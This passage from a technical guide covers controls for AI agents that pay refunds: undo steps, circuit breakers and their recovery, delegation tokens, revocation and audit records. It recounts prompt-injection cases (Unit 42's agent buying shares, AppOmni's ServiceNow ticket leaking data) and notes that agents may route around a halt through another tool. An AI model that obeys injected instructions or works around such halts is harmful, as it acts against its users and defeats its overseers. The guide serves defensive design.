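Undoing steps in reverse order protects steps that depend on earlier ones. If the shop removes the "pending" mark before cancelling a scheduled payment, another agent could see an unpaid order and send a second refund in between. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* says exact reverse order isn't always necessary, and that it can be better to start with the data most sensitive to inconsistency.

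Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. The coordinator can undo earlier steps until the pivot, but after that it must complete the remaining steps, so each of them must be safe to repeat. The breaker tripped after the payment, which is the pivot here, so the right recovery is to mark the order as refunded rather than take the $80 back.

Some actions have no compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending an email. Showing an outsider a confidential file, deleting data that has no backup, and paying a fraudster who has already withdrawn the money are also irreversible. Other actions are only partly reversible; for example, cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund. Microsoft recommends placing irreversible steps after all critical checks,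 which for Alice means looking up the order before paying.

A compensating action is a new operation that can itself fail or end with an unknown outcome, so it needs its own idempotency key. It also needs its own authority, because the halt may have withdrawn the billing agent's credentials. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, treats compensation as a separately authorised operation. A credential limited to undo steps would give the coordinator that authority.

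The undo steps should also be written in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, because the model can hallucinate either.

The Toolkit's draft retries a failed step twice by default and then compensates the completed steps in reverse order. Its saga rules don't require idempotency keys, so a payment that times out could be sent three times. An installer can test this with a dummy payment tool that records each refund but never replies.

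Some cases will still need a person. Zhu and colleagues tried four recovery methods on 37 simulated cases, and each confirmed safe completion in only 28, even though the software was given the possible delays and failures in advance. Rollback mechanisms are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

### Automatic or manual recovery

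In the usual design, an open breaker waits for a timer to expire, then becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. AWS gives 30 seconds as an example of the wait. If the trial calls succeed, the breaker closes and normal work resumes. If one fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts. Limiting the trial calls also protects a recovering service from a sudden flood of requests.

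The Toolkit's draft defines a half-open state with settings for a 60-second wait, at most three trial calls, and three successes before the breaker closes. Microsoft marks these settings as reserved, and no code in the preview puts the breaker into that state. The breaker therefore stays open after the wait until a person calls `force_close()` or `reset()`.

Automatic recovery suits outages because they often end on their own. Suppose a ten-minute payment outage trips the breaker at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody resets it until 9 a.m. on Monday. The agent is stopped for 63 hours. At 1,000 refunds a day, about 2,600 customers have to wait for their money.

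Manual recovery suits faults in the agent, such as a corrupted prompt or a hijacked goal, because they don't clear up on their own in 60 seconds. Each trial call may also be a real refund to the wrong person, and if the payment service accepts those refunds, the breaker counts them as successes and closes. Someone needs to find the cause before the agent resumes. For isolated agents, AWS recommends that more than one person authorise the return to service.

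Trial calls are also weak evidence when a fault is partial. If one refund in five fails independently, three trial calls will all succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³), and the breaker will close with the fault still present. Requiring ten successful trial calls would reduce that to about 11%.

A breaker that makes one trial call a minute will make 1,440 failed calls during a fault that lasts all day. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles after each failure, the breaker will make only ten, but it may keep blocking calls for hours after the service recovers. Microsoft's cloud guide suggests checking the service with a special health request instead, which avoids using a customer's refund as the test.

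Alice could sensibly use automatic recovery when the payment service is down and manual recovery when the agent broke a rule, exceeded a spending limit or left payments with unknown outcomes. The Toolkit's preview needs extra code for automatic recovery. Its manual reset also switches the breaker straight from open to closed, so the whole weekend's backlog could reach the payment service at once unless something else limits the rate.

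### How halts fail and what the logs show

Developers generally want agents to work around broken tools, so an agent may treat an open breaker as one more broken tool and issue store credit instead of a refund. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, an agent is expected to use the "send" tool for email if the "forward" tool is broken. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests similar replanning, with a prompt that suggests trying other combinations of tools and stopping only if none works.

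In the logs, this appears as a refused call followed by a successful call to a different tool for the same customer or amount. The breaker should therefore block every tool that can move money, not just the one that failed. A fallback to a second payment provider is fine when the first is down, but it lets the agent bypass the halt when the agent itself is at fault.

**The breaker resets before the fault is fixed.** The log shows the breaker alternating between open and closed, with the same reason each time. With a threshold of five, every reset allows at least five more failing calls. The Toolkit can hide part of this pattern because its standard export of a breaker's history contains only the last ten state changes (five full cycles), and its alert system suppresses repeats of an alert for five minutes unless a "resolved" message arrives in between. Operators should store every change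 elsewhere and raise a separate alert for, say, three trips in an hour.

**False alarms stop useful work.** In a false alarm, the breaker opens even though the payment service's own log looks healthy and other agents' calls succeed. The number of refused refunds measures how much work each one blocked. When false alarms are frequent, staff also learn to reset the breaker without investigating, and resets within seconds of a trip are a sign of this. The Toolkit's reset record includes a reason but has no field for the person responsible, so the company has to record that separately.

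**Someone trips the breaker on purpose.** An attacker may be able to stop refunds for everyone by sending a few requests designed to fail. The sign is a run of failures that share a customer, an account or an unusual input, while other requests succeed. If the harness counts failures by source, it can block that source and keep refunds running. Automatic recovery limits how long each stoppage lasts, but the attacker can cause another.

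**The breaker itself fails.** If calls succeed after the log shows the breaker as open, something is bypassing it or it has lost its state, perhaps in a restart. A series of refusals with no trip before them is a sign of the opposite fault. In the Toolkit's draft, an error while checking the breaker counts as a refusal, so a software fault can stop an agent that has not reached any failure threshold.

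### When the control cannot decide

A control fails closed if it refuses calls when it can't reach a decision, and fails open if it allows them. The Toolkit's draft requires its circuit breakers to fail closed. That is right for payments, but one rule doesn't suit every action:

| Action | If the breaker cannot decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, deleting, changing access rights | Refuse | A delay usually costs less than a wrong action |
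| Sending email or posting publicly | Hold in a queue | Nobody can take the message back |
| Looking up an order's status | Allow and log | Staff need it, and it changes nothing |
| Reading confidential records | Refuse | Disclosure is irreversible |
| Raising an alarm or cancelling a payment | Allow and log | Refusing would leave the harm in place |
| Controlling equipment in operation | Switch to a preset safe state | Stopping may be as dangerous as continuing |

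Munirathinam's software checks changes to a cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It deliberately fails open, because if it failed closed, a fault in the checker could block every change it governs. Changes therefore go through unchecked while the checker is down, so its failure needs its own alert.

Stopping an agent abruptly can be dangerous. If it adjusts the cooling in a data centre, blocking its calls leaves the cooling at its last setting while the machines keep producing heat. If it is halfway through converting a database, an immediate halt may leave the company's website unable to read either format. Under Munirathinam's proposed halt standard, an agent would complete only the minimal step needed to reach a safe state. But an agent halted for misconduct is a poor judge of that step. The operator should define the safe state in advance and have ordinary code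 bring the system to it. For the cooling, a simple thermostat could take over.

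## Recording which agent acted for whom

After a halt, someone has to find out who authorised the payments that went through. Suppose the finance department asks about the $80 refund for order 1042, and Alice doesn't remember it. They may be able to tell from the payment log who authorised it, depending on which credential the billing agent used.

### Impersonation, delegation and shared accounts

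The simplest way to let an agent work for Alice is to give it a credential that identifies it as Alice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls this impersonation. The payment service can't distinguish the agent from Alice, so the log entry reads "Alice, refund, $80", as if she had issued the refund herself.

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the credential names both parties, so the log records "billing agent for Alice, refund, $80". An impersonation credential can also be narrow, short-lived or valid for a single use, which reduces the damage an agent can do, but the log still omits the agent's name.

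With a shared service account, the log shows even less about who acted. Suppose the shop's ten billing agents work for fifty support staff and share the key to one account, "refund-service". Each log entry could then come from any of 500 combinations of person and agent. If an attacker hijacks one agent, the shop has to change the key, which stops all ten. A "requested by" field doesn't reliably identify the person if the agent fills it in.

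In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the industry group Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), Bucci and Lu point out that people share credentials when a system gives them no way to pass on part of their permissions. A ban on sharing is therefore unlikely to work until the shop can easily issue credentials with limited permissions.

### The refund, token by token

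OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind many requests such as "allow this calendar app to read your flight bookings". An authorization server issues a token, which the app presents to the airline. The tokens here are signed lists of named values, called claims. In a token exchange, a program gets a new token by sending a subject token for the person it works for and an actor token for itself.

If the program sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. Even if it also sends an actor token, the server's configuration determines whether the new token names both parties, so an installer should decode a new token to check.

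Alice's refund needs two token exchanges. When she signs in, the server issues token 1. The planning agent's harness exchanges token 1 for token 2 and sends token 2 and the approved refunds to the billing agent. The billing agent's harness exchanges token 2 for token 3 and presents token 3 to the payment service.

| Claim | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`: the person served | Alice | Alice | Alice |
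| `act`: who is acting | None | Planning agent | Billing agent, with the planning agent nested inside |
| `may_act`: who may act next | Planning agent | Billing agent | None |
| `aud`: where the token is valid | Authorization server | Billing agent | Payment service |
| `scope`: what it permits | Read orders, create refunds, email customers | Read orders, create refunds | Create refunds |
| `exp`: when it expires | 17:00 | 09:30 | 09:20 |

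To look up an order before paying, the billing agent would make a separate exchange for a token that the order system accepts. Written out, token 3 looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "exp": 1791364800,
  "sub": "alice@shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
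  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, and `exp` is a time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 09:20 UTC on 7 October 2026). The outermost `act` is the current actor, and the most deeply nested one is the earliest.

The nested names record earlier actors but don't control access. Under the standard, a service that receives a token must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the shop bans the planning agent at 09:10, the payment service should not refuse token 3 just because it names that agent as an earlier actor. The ban has to take effect at the second exchange, when the planning agent is still the current actor in token 2 and the authorization server can refuse to issue token 3.

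The history also lacks detail. Expiry times and audiences have no meaning inside an `act` claim, so token 3 shows who took part but not what each agent was allowed to do. Only the authorization server's log would show that Alice's first token also covered emailing customers. The same agent may appear twice if it exchanges a token twice, because the standard has no rule for merging repeats.

The standard also doesn't require the scope to shrink at each step. Jones suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes but leaves both to the server. The standard doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling token 1 may leave token 3 working until it expires. The server should require every program that asks for an exchange to prove its identity, since otherwise a thief can trade one stolen token for others.

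### A signature from Alice

In a token exchange, the authorization server vouches for the whole record and Alice signs nothing. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding her signature. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that handles sign-in, and uses these tokens:

- An ID token from the sign-in provider describes Alice.
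- An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and known limits.
- A delegation token, which Alice signs, refers to the other two and sets out the agent's scope and when its authority ends.

The delegation token can refer to the other tokens by hash, a short value that changes whenever the document it is computed from changes. If someone substitutes another agent's ID token, the hashes no longer match and the service can refuse the request.

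The agent-ID token could also prevent mistakes that arise when an agent can't read part of a record. In a hypothetical case from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The agent can read only text, but the patient's records include a video assessment. It produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. A token listing the agent's limits could have let the portal request human review of the video.

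South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks ("settle last week's approved refunds") and limiting its resources ("the order database and the refund tool"). They recommend enforcing the resource limits, because ordinary software can check them reliably. A language model can translate Alice's plain-English instruction into resource limits, which she then reviews. But unless the refund tool can check which refunds the shop approved last week, an agent with access to it can refund any order.

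Few support workers have their own signing keys, so the company's software would probably hold a key for each of them and sign when they click "approve". Alice's signature would then prove that someone used her session, but not that she read the terms. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many approval requests grant them without looking.

### Chains in which each link can only narrow

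The three tokens describe a handover from a person to an agent. When agents pass work on to other agents, each can sign its own handover. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), the draft identity specification for the Agent Governance Toolkit, describes such a chain. Each agent signs with its private key, and others use its public key to check the signature.

Suppose the billing agent passes refunds in foreign currencies to a currency agent. The chain then has two links:

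| Link | From | To | Sender's permissions | Permissions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planning agent | Billing agent | Read orders, create refunds, email customers | Read orders, create refunds |
| 1 | Billing agent | Currency agent | Read orders, create refunds | Create refunds |

Each link also contains the sender's signature, a hash of the link and the hash of the previous link. A payment service that receives the chain should check it in this order:

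1. Verify each signature with the sender's public key.
2. Recompute each hash and compare it with the copy in the next link. A mismatch means that someone has changed, removed or reordered a link.
3. Check that the receiver of each link is the sender of the next.
4. Check that the sender had every permission it passed on.
5. Check that the chain is no longer than the limit.
6. Check that the agent making the request is the last receiver in the chain.

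"Narrow" includes passing on permissions unchanged. *Multi-Agent Delegation Chains*, a Microsoft tutorial for the Toolkit, gives an example of this. But the specification forbids passing on the wildcard `*`, which stands for every permission.

The specification's own checks are weaker than this list. If a link's sender is unknown to the verifier, the verifier must skip the signature check rather than treat it as failed. The hashes don't make up for this, because anyone can compute them without a key. An attacker could therefore invent a sender, write a link from it to an agent the attacker controls, and compute matching hashes. A payment service should hold every permitted sender's public key and refuse any chain in which it would have to skip a signature check.

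The narrowing rule has a gap too. The draft compares the two lists of permissions within each link, but none of its listed chain checks compares one link with the next. The billing agent could claim in link 1 that it has permission to change bank details, even though link 0 never gave it that permission, then pass the permission on and satisfy every listed check. A separate check against the Toolkit's register of agents would catch this, because it compares each agent's registered permissions with its parent's.

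The tutorial's sample code has a related flaw. It finds the chain by looking up each agent's parent, and if a parent is missing from the register, it stops and returns the part it has found. If a billing agent's parent is missing, the code returns only the billing agent, and the narrowing check passes because it has nothing to compare.

An installer can test the running code by submitting three chains that the payment service should refuse: one with an unknown sender, one whose second link lists extra permissions, and one with a missing parent. The draft doesn't list which fields the signature has to cover, so it is also worth changing each field of a valid link in turn and checking that the service refuses the result.

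### Depth, expiry and totals

A depth limit caps how many times agents can pass authority on. The Toolkit's draft sets the default limit to 10 for creating delegated agents and 5 for the links in a chain. Both are generous, since if every agent creates three others, a limit of 5 allows 363 delegated agents and a limit of 10 allows 88,572. Alice's refunds need at most two links, so with the limit set to 2, a third handover produces an error that someone can investigate.

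Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works. The Toolkit's credentials last 15 minutes by default, and software can replace them when less than 60 seconds remain. At one refund a second, a thief with a fresh credential could still send about 900 refunds, so expiry doesn't replace a limit on amounts.

The links in a chain have no expiry field, and an agent's identity never expires unless someone sets a date. A chain signed in January can therefore pass every chain check in December. In the tutorial, one delegated agent expires after 24 hours, which is a sensible precedent for a job like Alice's backlog. An installer should also check each credential's resource list, because under the draft an empty list grants access to everything.

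The narrowing rule doesn't limit how much agents can spend in total. Suppose the planning agent may refund up to $1,000 and passes the same limit to ten billing agents. Each delegation follows the rule, but together the billing agents can refund $10,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves part of a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential for each transaction. If nine agents have already reserved $100 each, the tenth can reserve at most $100. A shop with a simpler setup could instead keep one running total in the payment tool.

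### The sponsor and the user

The Toolkit binds every agent to a human sponsor, identified by an email address, and a delegated agent inherits its parent's sponsor. Microsoft's reason is that an agent cannot be held legally or organisationally accountable, so its actions must trace back to a person.

The binding is only as reliable as the sponsor's email address. The draft requires the address to contain an @ sign, and the flag for a verified sponsor is off by default. The tutorial passes "platform-team" as the sponsor of a delegated agent, although that is neither an email address nor a person. An installer should check that sponsors are current employees and find out what happens to an agent when its sponsor leaves.

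The sponsor and the first principal may also be different people. If the head of payments sponsors the planning agent and fifty support workers use it, every refund traces to the head of payments. The chain shows that Alice asked for this refund only if each link includes the Toolkit's user context, which holds the user's identifier, roles and permissions. This field is optional, so a chain can pass every check without any record of Alice.

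### Tokens that agents can narrow on their own

Token exchange normally requires a call to the authorization server at every handover, but in the Toolkit's chain, an agent can narrow its permissions by signing a new link. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, also allow permissions to be narrowed without contacting the issuer, and use a simpler mechanism.

A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The payment service keeps a secret key k and issues a token with the identifier id and the code s₀:

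s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

Whoever holds the token can add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the current code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The planning agent adds two caveats, c₁ ("refunds only") and c₂ ("order 1042, at most $80"), and gives the billing agent id, c₁, c₂ and s₂. The billing agent can add more caveats, but it can't remove c₂ without s₁, which it never received. The payment service recomputes the codes from k and accepts the request only if the last code matches and the request satisfies every caveat.

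Macaroons limit authority well but are a poor record of who delegated it, because a caveat doesn't show who added it. Only a service with the secret key can check a macaroon. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token.

| Format | Can an agent narrow it without the issuer? | Does it name each agent? | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
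| OAuth token exchange | No | Yes, if the server records them | The issuer's public key |
| Toolkit chain | Yes | Yes | Every sender's public key |
| Macaroon | Yes | Only if a caveat does | The issuer's secret key |
| Biscuit | Yes | Only if someone adds the names | The issuer's public key |

However, calling the authorization server lets it refuse a handover and log all handovers in one place. If agents narrow tokens on their own, their harnesses have to record each handover, or nobody can reconstruct it later.

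### The authority record and the activity trace

A delegation chain can show that the billing agent had permission to pay refunds, but not why it refunded order 1042. To find the reason, an investigator needs an activity trace, a record of which task started which. Each task in the trace has its own identifier and stores its parent's. Engineers already keep such traces for ordinary software, often with the open-source OpenTelemetry tools.

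The delegation chain and the trace can look alike, since both may start with Alice and branch out through the agents. But if the billing agent pays forty refunds under one delegation, the refunds all share one chain, while each has its own branch in the trace. A customer's email can start a task, so it belongs in the trace but not in the chain, because the customer has no authority to pass on. If a timer starts the refunds every night, the trace begins with the timer, but the chain still leads back to whoever authorised the schedule.

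Bucci and Lu recommend recording the basis on which each action was authorised as well as the action itself. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two industry coalitions made a similar request, according to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They want logs that separate what the person intended from what the agent did. For the $80 refund, an investigator would need the following fields:

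| Field | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First principal and original instruction | Authority | Alice: "settle last week's approved refunds" |
| Sponsor | Authority | Head of payments |
| Each agent in order, with its version | Authority | Planning agent 3.2, billing agent 1.8 |
| Permissions at each handover | Authority | Read orders, create refunds |
| Issuer or signer, start and expiry | Authority | Login server, 09:05 to 09:20 |
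| Decision and the rule behind it | Authority | Allowed, refund policy 14 |
| Credential identifier | Both | cred_71f0 |
| Task and parent task | Trace | Task 88, started by task 12 |
| Input that started the task | Trace | Customer email 7731 |
| Tool and arguments | Trace | Refund, order 1042, $80 |
| Idempotency key | Trace | R-5531 |
| Time and outcome | Trace | 09:14:02, confirmed |

The credential identifier connects the two records, so the harness should write it beside every tool call. The harness should never log the credential itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use the credential. The Toolkit stores only a hash of each credential for the same reason.

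With these fields, the finance department can work backwards from the payment. The credential identifier leads to the chain, which shows that the billing agent had permission to create refunds on Alice's behalf. The trace leads to email 7731. If order 1042 wasn't among last week's approved refunds, the permission was valid but the payment went beyond Alice's instruction. The department can then read the email to check whether it misled the planning agent into misusing its authority, a problem known as the confused deputy.

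### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

The nested `act` claim has been part of an IETF standard since January 2020. Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose ways to strengthen it. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after about six months unless someone renews it, and publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write the `act` claim across several kinds of token. The draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026. A service normally has to trust the latest issuer to have copied the earlier names accurately, so a companion, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, adds separately signed evidence for the earlier steps.

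*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check an actor chain across token exchanges. Some reveal the full chain and others only part of it. Partial disclosure would suit a shop that doesn't want an outside payment company to see its internal agents. The June version expires on 17 December 2026.

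*OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) adds a claim, `delegation_chain`, that holds structured records of the handovers. An earlier version, *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), lists the records from the most recent handover to the earliest. These proposals overlap, and a service built for one may not be able to read the others.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI". It still describes a potential project and invites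 further comments to inform a draft project description. Auditors therefore can't yet check an installation against NIST guidance from this project.

The DIF report by Bucci and Lu is marked "Pre-Draft", and its abstract is still the placeholder "add text here". It is useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor, but it doesn't define a token format.

Companies have moved faster on payments. *Provable Authority* lists protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. Google's protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate bound to the transaction's contents, and returns a receipt. A mandate for "order 1042, $80" is much narrower than permission to create refunds, so a thief could do far less with a stolen one.

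Alice's company can deploy token exchange now and keep the two records in its own format. If it stores each handover as a separate entry with the fields above, it should be able to convert the entries to whichever chain format the IETF adopts. It could not convert a single text field such as "billing agent for Alice".

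## How delegation records fail

Every link in a delegation chain can be valid even when the principal didn't want the resulting action. For example, if a customer's email misleads the planning agent into approving a refund that the shop doesn't owe, the signatures and permissions behind the payment are all still valid.

Bucci, Caballero and Karp treat this as a failure of authority in a system that is otherwise working as designed in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They argue that services should check authority at each action, not just when they issue a credential. Such a check would catch an agent whose authority has lapsed, but not necessarily one that a customer's email has misled.

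### The confused deputy

The problem is older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in the system's own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records.

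Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence to write in the system directory. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why the obvious repairs fail. Users sometimes have good reason to send output to another directory, so a ban would block legitimate work. Checking only for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed.

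Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. If users had to supply a capability for the output file, this user couldn't have supplied one for the billing file.

An agent that reads customers' emails also combines two sources, taking the request from the customer and the permission to pay from Alice. The compiler's programmers could have tracked which file name came from the user. But a language model reads Alice's instruction and the customer's email as one stream of text, so the harness can't reliably tell which passage led to a tool call.

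Capabilities still help when someone can list the actions in advance. If Alice has already approved forty refunds, the shop can issue forty credentials, each valid for one order and one amount. A hostile email might then change which refund the agent pays first, but it couldn't add a forty-first. This doesn't work if the planning agent's job is to read the emails and decide who is owed money.

### Ten unrequested shares

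Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a confused deputy attack in late 2025. In the demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passes the question to a malicious research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant sends extra instructions in the same session, and the financial assistant follows them and buys 10 shares.

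The financial assistant's activity log shows the request for news in row 7 and the answer in row 12. Rows 8 to 11 contain four actions the user never asked for, including the purchase. Unit 42's developer screen displayed these steps, but a typical chat interface would show the user only the news summary. Unit 42 built both agents for the demonstration and had not seen the attack used against real systems.

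A delegation chain for the purchase would run from the user to the financial assistant, which had access to the trading tool. The research assistant wouldn't appear in that chain, because it only sent text. An activity trace would help an investigator more, since it would show a share purchase inside a task that began as a request for news.

In Unit 42's log, the financial assistant made the purchase. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, instead writes that the research assistant inherited access to the trading tool, and he recommends credentials that narrow at each handover. Narrowing the research assistant's permissions would not have stopped the purchase, since the financial assistant made it. The financial assistant's authority was too broad for the task. For the news request, its harness could have given it a credential that didn't permit trades.

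Unit 42 recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification. It also proposes a "task anchor", a record of the original request that software compares with later instructions. A share purchase after a request for news would be much easier to detect this way than a wrong refund in a batch of refunds. Unit 42 gives no detection rate. Signed agent identities would prevent impersonation, but as Unit 42 acknowledges, they don't help when an attacker has subverted a trusted agent.

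### A ticket that recruited a second agent

The security company AppOmni found a similar problem in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agent platform. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November, although Kolhe dates it to October.

AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello put instructions in the description of a support ticket, using an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. When an administrator asked an agent to work on the ticket, the agent recruited a second agent with permission to read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the system and to give a user the administrator role.

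The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the interaction, not those of Costello, who wrote the ticket. A delegation record would therefore accurately show "records agent for administrator, update ticket", and Costello's account would appear only as the ticket's author. To make Costello's involvement visible, the activity trace should store the author and identifier of every text an agent reads.

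ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. By default, the platform put agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other. AppOmni recommends separating agents into small teams, so that one that summarises tickets can't recruit one that edits records. It also recommends that a person approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email.

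Another ServiceNow flaw could have made the record itself false. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that an attacker who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and trigger agent actions. The delegation chain from such a session would name the impersonated employee as the first principal. An investigator should check how the first principal signed in before relying on the rest of the chain. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow fixed the flaw in most of the systems it hosts, and that there was no evidence of exploitation.

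### Calls made after a credential is withdrawn

Suppose the shop issues the billing agent a credential that lasts 15 minutes, then immediately discovers that an attacker controls the agent and withdraws the credential. The payment service checks only the expiry time, so at 10 calls a minute the agent can make up to 150 more calls. If withdrawals come at random moments in a credential's life, the average is 75.

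The shop can shorten the lifetime, or the payment service can ask the issuer about the credential's status on every call. The table assumes one agent making 10 calls a minute for eight hours:

| Method | Most calls after withdrawal | Requests to the issuer per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute credential | 150 | 32 |
| 5-minute credential | 50 | 96 |
| 1-minute credential | 10 | 480 |
| Status check on every call | Only calls already under way | 4,800 |

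A shorter lifetime helps only if the issuer refuses to renew a withdrawn agent's credential. By default, the Toolkit also treats a credential as due for replacement when less than 60 seconds remain, so a one-minute credential would be due almost as soon as it was issued.

Checking every call stops the agent sooner but makes every payment depend on the issuer. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, a payment service that fails closed stops all refunds during that time. A sensible compromise is to check status before each payment and rely on expiry for order lookups. Even then, Bucci and colleagues point out that a withdrawal and a request can be in transit at the same time.

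Microsoft's draft identity specification for the Toolkit says a credential is valid only if its status is "active" and it has not expired. It also says a replaced credential, whose status is "rotated", remains valid for a brief overlap, which contradicts the first rule. An installer should replace a test agent's credential, withdraw the agent, and check that the payment service refuses both the old credential and the new one.

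Two other features of the draft can delay or undo a withdrawal. Agents keep the result of a successful identity check for 15 minutes by default, so a billing agent may continue to accept a planning agent that the shop has just suspended. Requiring a fresh check each time avoids this. The draft also treats any agent missing from the revocation list as not revoked. If the list is kept only in memory, a restart could erase every withdrawal. Storing the list in a file, which the draft supports, is safer.

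### Withdrawing a whole chain

Withdrawing one agent's authority should also stop the agents below it. Suppose the shop withdraws the planning agent's authority, but each service checks only the expiry of the credential it receives. Just before the planning agent's 15-minute credential expires, it delegates to the billing agent, which gets a fresh 15-minute credential. The billing agent delegates to the currency agent in the same way, just before its own credential expires. The last credential can expire almost 45 minutes after the withdrawal.

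One remedy is a rule that no credential may outlast the one above it. That reduces the maximum delay from 45 minutes to 15, but the draft's delegation rules don't require it.

A faster remedy is to check before each payment that every agent in the chain is still active. The Toolkit's register can do this by following each agent's record to its parent. The payment service also needs the separate check of the chain's links and hashes, but that check doesn't cover the agents' current status, so a chain can pass it after the shop has withdrawn the planning agent.

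Sometimes an agent keeps its authority because nobody notices that its job is finished. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". If Alice's forty refunds are done by 11:00 but the harness keeps renewing the billing agent's credential, the agent can still pay refunds at midnight. The harness should stop renewing the credential when the fortieth refund is confirmed.

The principal, the person the agents are acting for, may also become unavailable. Bucci and colleagues propose that services check whether the principal can still direct or cancel the work, with separate rules for someone who is briefly away, impaired or permanently incapacitated. They leave open who should make that judgment. A simpler rule for Alice's shop would be to suspend an employee's delegations when the employee leaves the job and assign them to a colleague during long absences.

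### When an empty list opens everything

Because Microsoft's draft treats an empty resource list as access to everything, narrowing a credential too far can widen it.

Suppose the billing agent's credential lists three orders, and the harness removes each one once its refund is paid. When the harness removes the last order, the credential covers every order in the shop. The list of permitted actions still applies, so an agent permitted only to create refunds can't delete orders, but it can now refund any of them.

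The same thing can happen at a handover. Suppose the planning agent's credential covers French and German orders, and the shop's policy limits the billing agent to Spanish ones. A program that keeps only the resources on both lists gets an empty list. The billing agent should have no access, but under the draft it can access orders from all countries.

A check that compares the two lists would miss the fault. Let R be a credential's resource list and A(R) the set of resources it can reach. Under the draft:

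A(R) = R if R contains anything, and A(R) = every resource if R is empty

Safe narrowing requires A(child) to be a subset of A(parent), but an empty list makes A(child) everything. The narrowing still appears valid because an empty list is a subset of any other list. The draft's narrowing rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers permitted actions and not resources.

The fault arises because an empty list can mean either "nobody set a limit" or "nothing is left". The safe rule is that an empty or missing list gives no access. If an agent needs every resource, its credential should contain an explicit marker that agents can't pass on. The draft already forbids agents from delegating its wildcard for permitted actions, and the same rule could cover resources.

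In a Kubernetes proposal for agent networking, an empty authorisation list denies all requests, which is the safe rule. An operator can test an installation by issuing a credential for order 1042, removing that order from the list, and trying to refund order 1043. The service should refuse the refund.

### Where the record stops

A chain can also end when work moves to another company's platform. Suppose the shop sends a refund request to an outside payment company, which checks the shop's credential and then uses its own account, "merchant-service", for the transfer. The payment company's log doesn't show Alice or the billing agent. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* says more generally that existing tools handle a single handover better than several.

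The shop and the payment company can connect their records by logging the same credential identifier and refund number. They also need to agree on what each permission means. The shop may use "create refunds" to mean returning money to the original card, while the payment company also takes it to permit transfers to a new account. Every signature would still be valid after the handover, but the agent could make transfers that the shop never meant to allow.

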